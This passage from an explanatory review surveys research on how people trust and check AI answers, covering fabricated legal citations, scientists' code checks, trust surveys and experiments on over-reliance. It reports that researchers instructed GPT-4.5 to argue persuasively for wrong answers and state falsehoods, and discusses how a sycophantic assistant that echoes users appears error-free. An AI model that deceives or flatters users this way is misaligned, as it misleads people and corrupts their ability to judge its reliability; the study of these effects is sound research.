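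Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in general, and watching may not explain the whole difference. The assistant was also wrong more than 90% of the time in the last round, far more often than a current model would be on such questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much harm an unchecked false answer does, but not of how often people encounter one. Among people who skipped the relevant part, those with a helpful assistant were 27 to 35 points more accurate than those with no assistant.

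Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, made checking easier by putting a web search button next to a chatbot. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. They saw the chatbot's answer first, and it was wrong on three of the six questions. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

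Most people either checked every answer or checked none. Not counting pages from other AI tools, 82 people opened at least one web page for every question, and 63 opened none. People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but they were more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots in general.

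It is less clear that these beliefs caused the checking. Participants rated each question's difficulty after answering it, and their trust in chatbots after the whole task. Someone who searched and found that the chatbot was wrong might have rated their trust lower as a result.

Money does not explain the pattern well. A correct answer earned 10 pence, the pay for about 29 seconds of work at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. People who searched for answers to all six questions probably did so out of habit, interest or a wish to do the task properly. The formula can show whether a check is worthwhile, but it predicts poorly who will check.

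Searching did not help much either, since people who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had picked questions on which search results are often misleading and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from those results. A person who searched could therefore easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot, so *d* was low. On questions with clearer sources, the same search would probably catch more errors.

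People who tended to consult other AI tools answered more accurately, but a given person did no better on the questions where they consulted more tools. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools rather than from the extra checking.

### Invented citations in court

Anyone can quickly and cheaply look up whether a case cited in a court filing exists, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that help. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs one minute to check each citation, which costs $5. If citing an invented case would cost the lawyer $2,500 and looking it up always reveals the problem, checking is worthwhile when more than one citation in 500 is invented.

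The risk has often looked much higher than that. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in specialised legal research tools. Those tools are now old, and the rates include errors other than invented cases, but rates that high justified looking up every citation.

Invented cases reach courts anyway. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would make other lawyers careful, an assumption he calls naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

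He was writing about a database of such cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

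New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools, but part of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. Subtracting these 1,390 cases from the database's total leaves 944 from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. So he has probably added many older cases since then, and he may do the same for recent months.

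Charlotin does not consider the number of cases in the *AI Hallucination Cases* database large, all things considered. But the database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Such errors are probably easier to catch in court filings than in most other documents, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look for them.

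No opposing side checks the references in a scientific paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites, where researchers post papers before publication, caught only a fraction of them. Authors who skip the check may never face a consequence, even though readers lose time looking for papers that don't exist.

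Most of the court cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. Some of them may underestimate *p* because they don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. Lawyers are less likely to be unaware of this after three years of publicity. But a lawyer may still bear only part of the loss, since a client can lose an appeal because of a bad filing. Courts can shift more of the loss onto the lawyer through fines and through rules that require filers to verify their citations.

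Warnings alone do not reliably make people check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited an invented case, promised it would not happen again, and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

The same article reports an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries checked them significantly more often, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted the system's mathematics, and some said they had too little time. A warning may therefore fail to change a person's estimate of *p*, and even if it succeeds, a deadline can leave too little time to check.

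In an experiment at the Wharton School, researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them after each task whether they had been right. People became less likely to follow faulty AI output, but some still did. The formula predicts this direction of change, because the payment raises the loss from a mistake and feedback can correct a person's estimate of *p*.

Even a lawyer who knows about the problem may make only the easiest correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used AI to revise a brief and did not verify the citations. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When the other side pointed out that some quotations were fabricated, he filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered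 him to personally pay $2,500.

The cases in that brief were real, so looking them up would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to read the decisions and compare them with the argument, which takes far longer than a minute per citation. If better tools stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the remaining errors will take more work to find.

### How scientists check AI-written code

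Running a program also takes little effort, but it reveals only some kinds of error. For example, a program that merges two tables may silently drop some of the rows. Suppose 20 of 100 AI-written programs are wrong, and 10 of those crash while the other 10 run but give the wrong result. Running all 100 exposes the 10 that crash, but 10 of the remaining 90, or about 11%, are still wrong.

Running the code is nevertheless the check that scientists mention most. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Each account described one recent task done with AI and how the researcher decided whether the result was acceptable.

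| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a graph | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

About half the accounts mentioned only one check. People probably checked more than they reported, because someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have looked at the results. Still, few mentioned automated tests when describing how they had checked AI-written code, although 28.7% of the respondents said that in their work generally they regularly used unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program.

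A quick check is sometimes enough. If a researcher asks for thicker lines on a graph, they can look at the graph and see whether the lines are thicker. When the task is to fix a bug, seeing that the error message is gone is weaker evidence of success, because the change may have broken something else. Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging. One respondent admitted to reading the code less and running it more as a project grew longer and more complicated, which is when reading takes the most effort.

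Researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This confidence had no detectable relationship with the number or kinds of checks they reported. It was correlated with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and their confidence in doing the task alone (0.30).

One explanation is that trust in the tool partly replaces checking. O'Brien and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI examined its output less critically. Another explanation is that short written accounts measure checking too crudely to reveal the relationship. Either way, a scientist's confidence that AI-written code is correct is weak evidence of how thoroughly they checked it.

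The accounts date from the summer of 2025, when most respondents were not using AI agents that run and test their own code. Such agents can make some checks almost effortless, but they also produce much more code that the scientist has not read. The scientist still has to decide whether the agent tested the right things, which a long list of passed tests does not show.

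## How people learn whom to trust, and what happens without feedback

The freelance designer had used her assistant for months, for invoices, emails and tax questions, before she asked about the contract clause. She trusts it partly because she has noticed few errors, though she may have missed others.

Suppose a user counts every answer as right unless they notice an error. If the system's accuracy is *a* and the user notices a share *s* of its errors, the system appears to have an accuracy of

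1 − (1 − *a*)*s*.

A system that is right 70% of the time appears 94% accurate to a user who notices 20% of its errors. Out of 100 answers, 30 are wrong and the user notices six. More experience does not correct the estimate. After 1,000 answers, the user has noticed about 60 of the 300 errors and still estimates 94%, probably with more confidence.

Differences in accuracy between systems also look smaller than they are. To a user who notices 20% of errors, a gap of 20 percentage points looks like a gap of four. If errors are easier to notice in one system than in another, the worse system can look better. A translation tool that is 90% accurate appears 92% accurate to someone who notices 80% of its errors, below the 94% in the first example. Training that makes errors more persuasive also makes a system appear more accurate. If a system stays 80% accurate but its users go from noticing 75%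 of its errors to noticing 56%, it goes from appearing 85% accurate to appearing 89% accurate.

Users can also mistake right answers for errors. If they do so for a share *f* of the right answers, the apparent accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), which can be lower than the true accuracy. With complete outcome feedback, users catch every error and recognize every right answer (*s* = 1 and *f* = 0), so the apparent accuracy equals the true accuracy.

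### Five conversations with an assistant

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn about an assistant with and without such feedback. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. In a preliminary test, people answered 47% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing.

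In Experiment 1, 123 students answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes per question. The advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. They warned the students that the advisor might not always be correct.

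The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It defended the right answer every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest. In the fifth conversation, about a question the student had been unsure of, the assistant always argued against the student's answer, and it was right for about half of the students. The students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same tasks without learning the answers. The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

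| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied less on an assistant that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Still, 61% of unsure students adopted the answer of an assistant they had just seen fail four times, while Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much students relied on it.

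These two experiments leave room for doubt. They took place at different times with different students, and about 90% of people in every group adopted the assistant's answer, so a good record could not have raised that figure much.

Experiment 3 dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and used only assistants that had always or never been right. For the fifth question, they chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched made a mistake. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer.

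| | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after a never-right record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more students in conversation than the one that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the margin of error with 97 students is about 20 percentage points either way, so a good record might have raised persuasion by up to 10 points. A benefit close to the 46 points seen with feedback is very unlikely.

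The 67% in the first row reflects a downside of feedback. These students had learned that the assistant had been right four times, and two thirds of them then gave up a right answer for its wrong one. Feedback protects people well against a system that is usually wrong, but less well against the occasional error of a system that is usually right, because people can't predict that error from the system's record.

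Good feedback seems to build trust in AI assistants. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students who knew about the record and 38% of those who did not. Their conclusion that trust starts high and is lost rather than gained is therefore probably too strong, though other evidence supports it. In Experiment 2, students were about as easy to persuade in later conversations as in the first. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, also found that human advisers acquire a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it.

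### AI advisers and human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 people online. Some played the adviser, and the rest sought advice from one of them or from GPT-5. Advisers, human or AI, defended the right answer in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone who sought advice received feedback.

Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI more. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

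The human advisers had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned, and many knew little about the subject. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A person who hears such reasons may give the adviser little credit when the answer turns out to be right. The experiment therefore compares an AI with poorly informed strangers, and people might respond differently to a lawyer or a doctor. It also had no group without feedback, so it cannot show whether people who lack feedback judge human advisers any better than AI ones.

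### Signs that people notice something

Some results suggest that people can partly recognise a bad assistant on their own. At the end of Experiment 2, students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often their assistant had been wrong. The average rating was 3.0 for the assistant that was always right, and 4.0 for both the one that was wrong half the time and the one that was always wrong. So students noticed a difference, but could not tell the two inaccurate assistants apart. In Experiment 3, students without feedback rated the never-right assistant as more deceptive, but their estimates of how often an assistant had been wrong did not depend on how often it actually had been.

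True claims were also more persuasive in the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record. In the first two experiments combined, the assistant persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 57% when it was false. Among students without feedback in Experiment 3, the figures were 65% and 59%, which was not a reliable difference.

In pooled data from all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, true claims had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. With one-line hints, true claims had no such advantage, so people probably detected weaknesses in the argument rather than simply finding the false answer implausible. This protection is limited because people mostly consult an assistant about things they are unsure of. Confidence was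 also a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments, as 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The apparent-accuracy formula helps explain why noticing some errors was not enough. In the first four conversations, the assistant agreed with each student twice and disagreed twice. In Experiment 2, students ended up agreeing with the always-right assistant in 83% of the disagreements and with the never-right one in 53%. If they kept their answers whenever the assistant agreed with them, and judged it by their own final answers, the always-right assistant would appear right about 92% of the time and the never-right one about 77%, a gap of 15 points instead of the true 100.

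Even that smaller gap had no visible effect on the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, the *s* in the formula is smaller than the share of errors people reject, because people sometimes reject an answer without trusting the system less.

### Learning from agreement

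Earlier experiments found that people can learn about advisers without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each volunteer was right about 71% of the time. After answering, the volunteer heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and could revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

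Over 500 rounds, the more accurate advisers had more influence, even on volunteers who never heard the tone. Those volunteers also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Pescetelli and Yeung explain the result by agreement. If a user is right with probability *u*, an adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-choice question with probability

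*ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*).

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser in 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 54%. Because the better adviser agrees more often, the user can tell them apart without seeing any correct answers. The user can judge advisers better by also considering their own confidence in each answer. If the user is 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser has only a 20% chance of being right, but if the user was guessing, they learn almost nothing from the disagreement.

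The method fails when the user knows nothing about the subject, because at *u* = 50% the formula gives 50% agreement whatever the adviser's accuracy. The students in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues got 49% of the initial questions right, so they could have learned almost nothing about an assistant's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. The researchers also deliberately removed the cue by having every assistant agree with the student on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two. The student had been highly confident about all four.

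The results are compatible because they concern different situations. People can learn from agreement when they have some knowledge of their own and enough cases, while Jones and colleagues studied what happens when agreement is uninformative. The designer can probably learn from agreement when she asks about her invoices, but probably not when she asks about contract law.

The form of the advice may matter as well. In one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's tasks, people estimated the years of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. As Jones and colleagues point out, a range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser knows little, and so does a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution. Advice that only picks one of two answers gives fewer such clues. Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers said "left" or "right" and sounded either sure or unsure, but they gave no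 reasons. A chatbot can argue for its answer, and if it persuades the user, the user counts the exchange as an agreement in its favour, when the initial disagreement should have counted against it.

Agreement is also misleading when an adviser shares the user's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the volunteer 80% of the time. It agreed with about 79% of the volunteer's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so its agreement was slight evidence that the volunteer had made a mistake. Without feedback, volunteers' trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed with them, not how often it was right. Accuracy and agreement both affected their revised answers, but agreement had the larger effect. Agreement raised trust even among volunteers who received feedback.

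If people judge an assistant by how often it agrees with them, a sycophantic one will do very well. An assistant that always repeated the view of a user who is right 70% of the time would also be right 70% of the time, but to that user it would appear never to make a mistake. An independent assistant that was always right would disagree with the same user in 30% of cases and look worse. Judging by agreement can therefore lead people to rely too much on a bad system or too little on a good one. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research by Lu and Yin that similarly found that when people get little feedback on performance, they fall back on rules of thumb that can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

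### From five conversations to months of use

The experiments by Jones and colleagues differ from ordinary use in several ways. The participants in the first three were students at one American university, and none of them earned more for correct answers. The experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the assistant to make its errors, and it argued hard for them. Participants had five short conversations in one session, while a regular user may have hundreds over several months.

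Some of these differences make the experimental task easier than real life. An assistant that is wrong every time gives people many more errors to notice than one that is wrong 5% of the time. If students could not tell an assistant that was always right from one that was always wrong after four conversations, a new user is unlikely to tell 95% accuracy from 90%. But over hundreds of conversations, people ask about subjects they know, come across contradictions and sometimes see how things turn out. We cannot tell from the experiments how much they learn from this.

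Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expect long use to widen the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. They call this growing gap *calibration debt*. They argue that each satisfactory interaction encourages more reliance, and that serious failures are too rare to correct it. If one in 500 answers contains a serious error, a user has an 82% chance of encountering none in 100 answers. The gap may then become visible only when an error does real damage.

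Calibration debt is a plausible idea, but Kasneci and Kasneci illustrate it with a schematic graph and have no data on its size. The experiments give it partial support at most. Students without feedback relied on the assistant far more than its record justified, but they did so from the beginning, and their reliance did not clearly grow. Testing for growth would require following users for months while someone else checked the answers they received, since the justified level of reliance depends on how often the system is right.

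### Does calibrated trust need an answer key?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust is the wrong goal for many decisions, because measuring a system's trustworthiness requires what they call an oracle, someone or something that can judge whether its outputs are correct. Without an oracle, there is no measure of trustworthiness to calibrate trust against.

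Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The hiker had good reason to trust the tool's measurement, but that is little evidence that taking the left path was a good decision. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience.

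Benk and Sokol borrow the distinction between small-world and large-world problems from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, such as a game of chance, a person can list the options, the possible states of the world and their consequences. In a *large-world* problem, some of these are unknown and may be unknowable. Calibration also assumes that the user's goals stay fixed, but people often work out what they want while they are deciding, and the AI may influence those goals. Relying on AI advice is then only one way to decide, alongside following a rule or proceeding in small steps. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people choose among these strategies and clarify their goals, instead of only supplying an answer to accept or reject.

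One reply is that calibration needs only a better definition. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers one that doesn't require a person to know the right answer when deciding. It defines the *reliance level* as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is the one an ideal decision-maker would have if they knew how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, given everything visible in the case.

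For example, suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 two-choice questions about contracts.

| Type of contract | Disagreements | AI right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Employment | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. An ideal decision-maker follows it only on consumer contracts and gets 80 right, 45 on consumer questions and 35 on employment questions. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50%. A real user might follow the AI on 40 consumer questions and 30 employment questions. If the user cannot tell good advice from bad within each type, this gives about 60 right answers, 20 fewer than the ideal.

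Guo and colleagues divide this loss into two parts. The user followed the AI 70 times. With 70 acceptances, the user could have gotten at most 72 answers right, by following the AI on all 50 consumer questions and 20 employment questions. The user therefore lost 80 − 72 = 8 right answers by relying on the AI too often, which is the *reliance loss*. The other 12 are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

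The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people AI help with multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. They suspected that explanations had not improved the results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Making people generally more sceptical would have helped much less than showing them where the AI was likely to fail.

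Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can attribute poor decisions in an experiment to bias only if participants had the information a rational person would need. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions about AI advice, only 10 met this standard. By that standard, the students in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback did not necessarily reason badly, because they had almost nothing apart from the quality of the arguments from which to learn the assistant's record.

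The decision-theoretic reply answers part of the objection. A user needs only a good estimate of how often the system is right on similar questions, not the correct answer to each one. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that, with practice, people can even learn to use an AI's misleading confidence scores. But someone still needs correct answers for a sample of cases. The ground truth appears in the formulas for both kinds of loss, and Hullman and colleagues require it for any study that evaluates decisions. Benk and Sokol respond that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when the decision problem is already settled, and they are right about questions that have no correct answer.

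However, their objection covers fewer cases than the hiker example suggests. Nobody can know in advance whether a particular hiker will fall, but records of past hikes could show how often people are injured on each path in a storm. The tool gave information about distance when the hiker needed information about safety, which could have been measured. Many other questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer or how a court would rule, have an answer now or will have one later, but users cannot check it. Calibrated trust is still a sensible goal for these questions, but users cannot reach it through their own experience. Someone with access to the answers has to measure the system's accuracy for them or create artificial feedback, for example by planting test cases.

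The designer faces both kinds of question. There is a correct answer to whether a court would enforce her clause, so it would help her to know how often the assistant is right about such clauses. But whether the new client is worth the risk of a lawsuit depends on how much she values security, income and the work itself, and knowing the assistant's accuracy couldn't settle that.

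## How trust leads to adoption and over-reliance

Trust could affect whether the designer asks the assistant about her contract and whether she accepts its answer. Surveys and models of technology adoption mostly concern the first decision, while experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong concern the second.

### Usefulness and trust as predictors of use

The best-known account of adoption is the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. According to the model, people intend to use a technology if they believe it will help them do their work and be easy to use, and this intention leads to use. Later versions add other beliefs, including trust. Researchers test these models mainly with questionnaires in which people rate how useful a system is, how much they trust it and how likely they are to use it. The researchers then calculate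 how well the ratings of usefulness and trust predict the intention to use the system.

Studies of AI mostly fit the model. Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios reviewed 60 of them in *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?* (2023) and found that perceived usefulness and trust both predicted willingness to use AI in several industries. But most of the studies relied on self-reports. An enthusiast may rate every statement highly, and people may come to trust a system because they already use it. The correlations therefore do not show how much more people would use AI if they trusted it more.

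### More use, but little stated trust

In surveys, trust and use have often not risen together, even though one might expect them to if trust encourages use. However, the surveys measured different kinds of trust.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large yearly survey. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Part of this fall may be because Stack Overflow added a neutral answer to the trust question in 2025.

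In its *Developer Survey 2026*, Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted AI output as part of their workflow and offered a new set of answer choices. The following results are from 14,304 people.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
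| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow concludes that 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures are not comparable, because a developer who trusts only output that is easy to verify counts towards the 87% but might have given a neutral or distrustful answer in 2025. The new answers are still more informative than a single level of trust, because they show that for nearly half of respondents, trust depends on verification, and that only about one in 15 trusts AI with important decisions.

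Developers' general attitude to AI changed less. The share with a favourable view fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026. Our World in Data points out that all these figures describe people who chose to take part, not a random sample of developers.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 38% of employed adults in the United States used chatbots for tasks at work. Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that about half of all adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Yet 40% of the 5,119 people surveyed expected AI to harm society, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). These answers concern AI's effects and the companies behind it, so people who gave them could still trust a chatbot to answer a factual question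 correctly, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

The widest international survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. But Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly.

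### Why people use systems they say they distrust

Some of the apparent conflict could arise because the people who use AI are not the people who distrust it. In the Pew survey, the 49% who had used a chatbot and the 40% who expected harm to society could be different people. But if 66% use AI regularly and more than half are unwilling to trust it, as in the Melbourne figures, at least 16% must do both.

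Falling trust is also compatible with acceptance models, because these models compare different people's trust rather than trust from one year to the next.

| | Trust AI | Of these, use it | Do not trust AI | Of these, use it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 32 | 60 | 24 | 56 |
| Year 2 | 30 | 27 | 70 | 45 | 72 |

In both years, people who trust AI are more likely to use it, as the models predict. But from the first year to the second, use rises from 56% to 72% while trust falls from 40% to 30%, because the tools have become more useful to everyone, including people who distrust them.

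People may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no better option. If the designer thinks her assistant is right about contract law 70% of the time, she might say in a survey that she does not trust it with legal questions. But following its answers still makes sense if she would be right only 50% of the time on her own.

Finally, people can limit their reliance to tasks where trust matters less. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of the developers who used AI for development used it to generate code in areas they knew well, while 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. A developer who knows an area well can notice errors in the code, so they do not need to trust the tool much.

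This kind of reliance is safe only if people check the output, because a developer who distrusts a tool but skips the check accepts the same errors as one who trusts it completely. The 48% of respondents who trust output they can easily verify did not say how often they verify it. Only about a fifth of the scientists whose accounts O'Brien and colleagues analysed mentioned reading AI-written code.

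### Aversion after visible errors

Two well-known findings about algorithms seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether a statistical model or a human would make forecasts that their pay depended on, such as how well business students would do. People who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

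In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's judgement and their own, and professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did.

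Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the algorithm err before they chose, while those in Logg and colleagues' experiments did not. This kind of aversion therefore depends on people noticing errors, through outcome feedback or in some other way. Someone who asks an assistant questions whose answers they cannot check is closer to the situation Logg and colleagues studied, and may never see the error that would put them off. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant's bad record reduced its influence only when students learned the correct answers.

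Aversion can do harm as well, because people may abandon a system after a few visible errors even if the alternative makes more.

### Accepting wrong answers to simple puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, on what people do when an AI assistant is wrong. Each participant answered seven puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

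The assistant was the language model GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions. For each puzzle, it randomly gave either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the assistant or ask it as much as they liked.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without an assistant answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Participants with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. The assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave round this to 15).

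These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the assistant, nearly half of the total. When people did open it, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% overstates how much the assistant misled people, since many would have given the same wrong answer without it. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure. People opened the assistant on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If it had no effect when they left it closed, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 of these puzzles on which they opened it.

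The assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77%, compared with 65% for people without an assistant. The assistant was right half the time, and average accuracy rose only from about 46% to 51%, so confidence increased roughly twice as much as accuracy.

People who trusted AI more used the assistant more often and were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. The odds of adopting a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation of trust, which is roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that trust is associated with over-reliance. However, participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles. In the first experiment nobody told them which answers were right, so going along with the assistant may have led people to report more trust. Shaw and Nave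 also did not try to raise or lower trust, which would have been a stronger test of whether it causes over-reliance.

People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to adopt wrong answers, perhaps because they could see that the sums did not work.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, time pressure reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71% when the assistant was right, which more than made up for the lack of time, but only 12% when it was wrong.

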